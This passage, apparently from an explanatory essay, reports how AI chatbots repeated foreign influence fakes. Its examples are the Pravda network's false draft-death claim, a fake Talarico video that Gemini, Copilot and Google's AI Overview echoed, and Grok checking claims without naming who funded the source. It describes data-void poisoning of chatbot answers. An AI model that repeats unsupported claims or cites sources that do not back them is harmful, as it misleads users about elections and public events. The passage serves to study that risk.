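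The two explanations can both be true. Anyone who invents a detailed story creates a data void, since nobody else has written about something that never happened. Decode39 describes a false claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing one river to avoid the draft. Eleven sites in the Pravda network spread it, and Anthropic's Claude repeated it. The dispute is about whether the network's operators meant to influence chatbots, which matters less to a user than whether a chatbot's answer is wrong.

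A later test was more reassuring about chatbots than about search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results did worst, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is fair, but people are most likely to ask them when a false story is spreading.

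### The fake Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. The video drew roughly 857,000 views in a day. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind a fabricated earthquake warning in Armenia.

By the next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim when NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. So was Google's AI Overview, which cited pages that didn't mention it. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, describes these findings in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September.

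Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident. She argues that they gave the story more authority and a much larger audience than a social media post could, but she doesn't say how many people asked about it. A voter would normally have to hear of the accusation before asking a chatbot about it, so chatbots may have done more to convince people than to reach them. X removed the first posts and suspended the accounts, but IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reports that copies were still circulating a week later.

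A new technical claim about AI can fall into the same gap. When a developer announces that its model did 80 to 90% of the work in a cyberattack, the web contains only the announcement and articles repeating it for the first few hours. A chatbot that answers before security researchers publish their objections may sound certain because it finds no disagreement. Brandt wants chatbots to warn users when little information is available, which would help with exaggerations made in good faith as well as Russian fakes.

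A chatbot can check a post's claims accurately without telling users who funds the source. DiResta found about 31 replies in which X's chatbot, Grok, had checked claims from Entorno Diario for sceptical users. In the replies she reviewed, Grok assessed the claims one at a time and never mentioned that the US government funded the site. Another user noticed the slant of Al-Fassel, the network's Arabic site, but suspected the wrong government and asked Grok three times whether the site was "Zionist".
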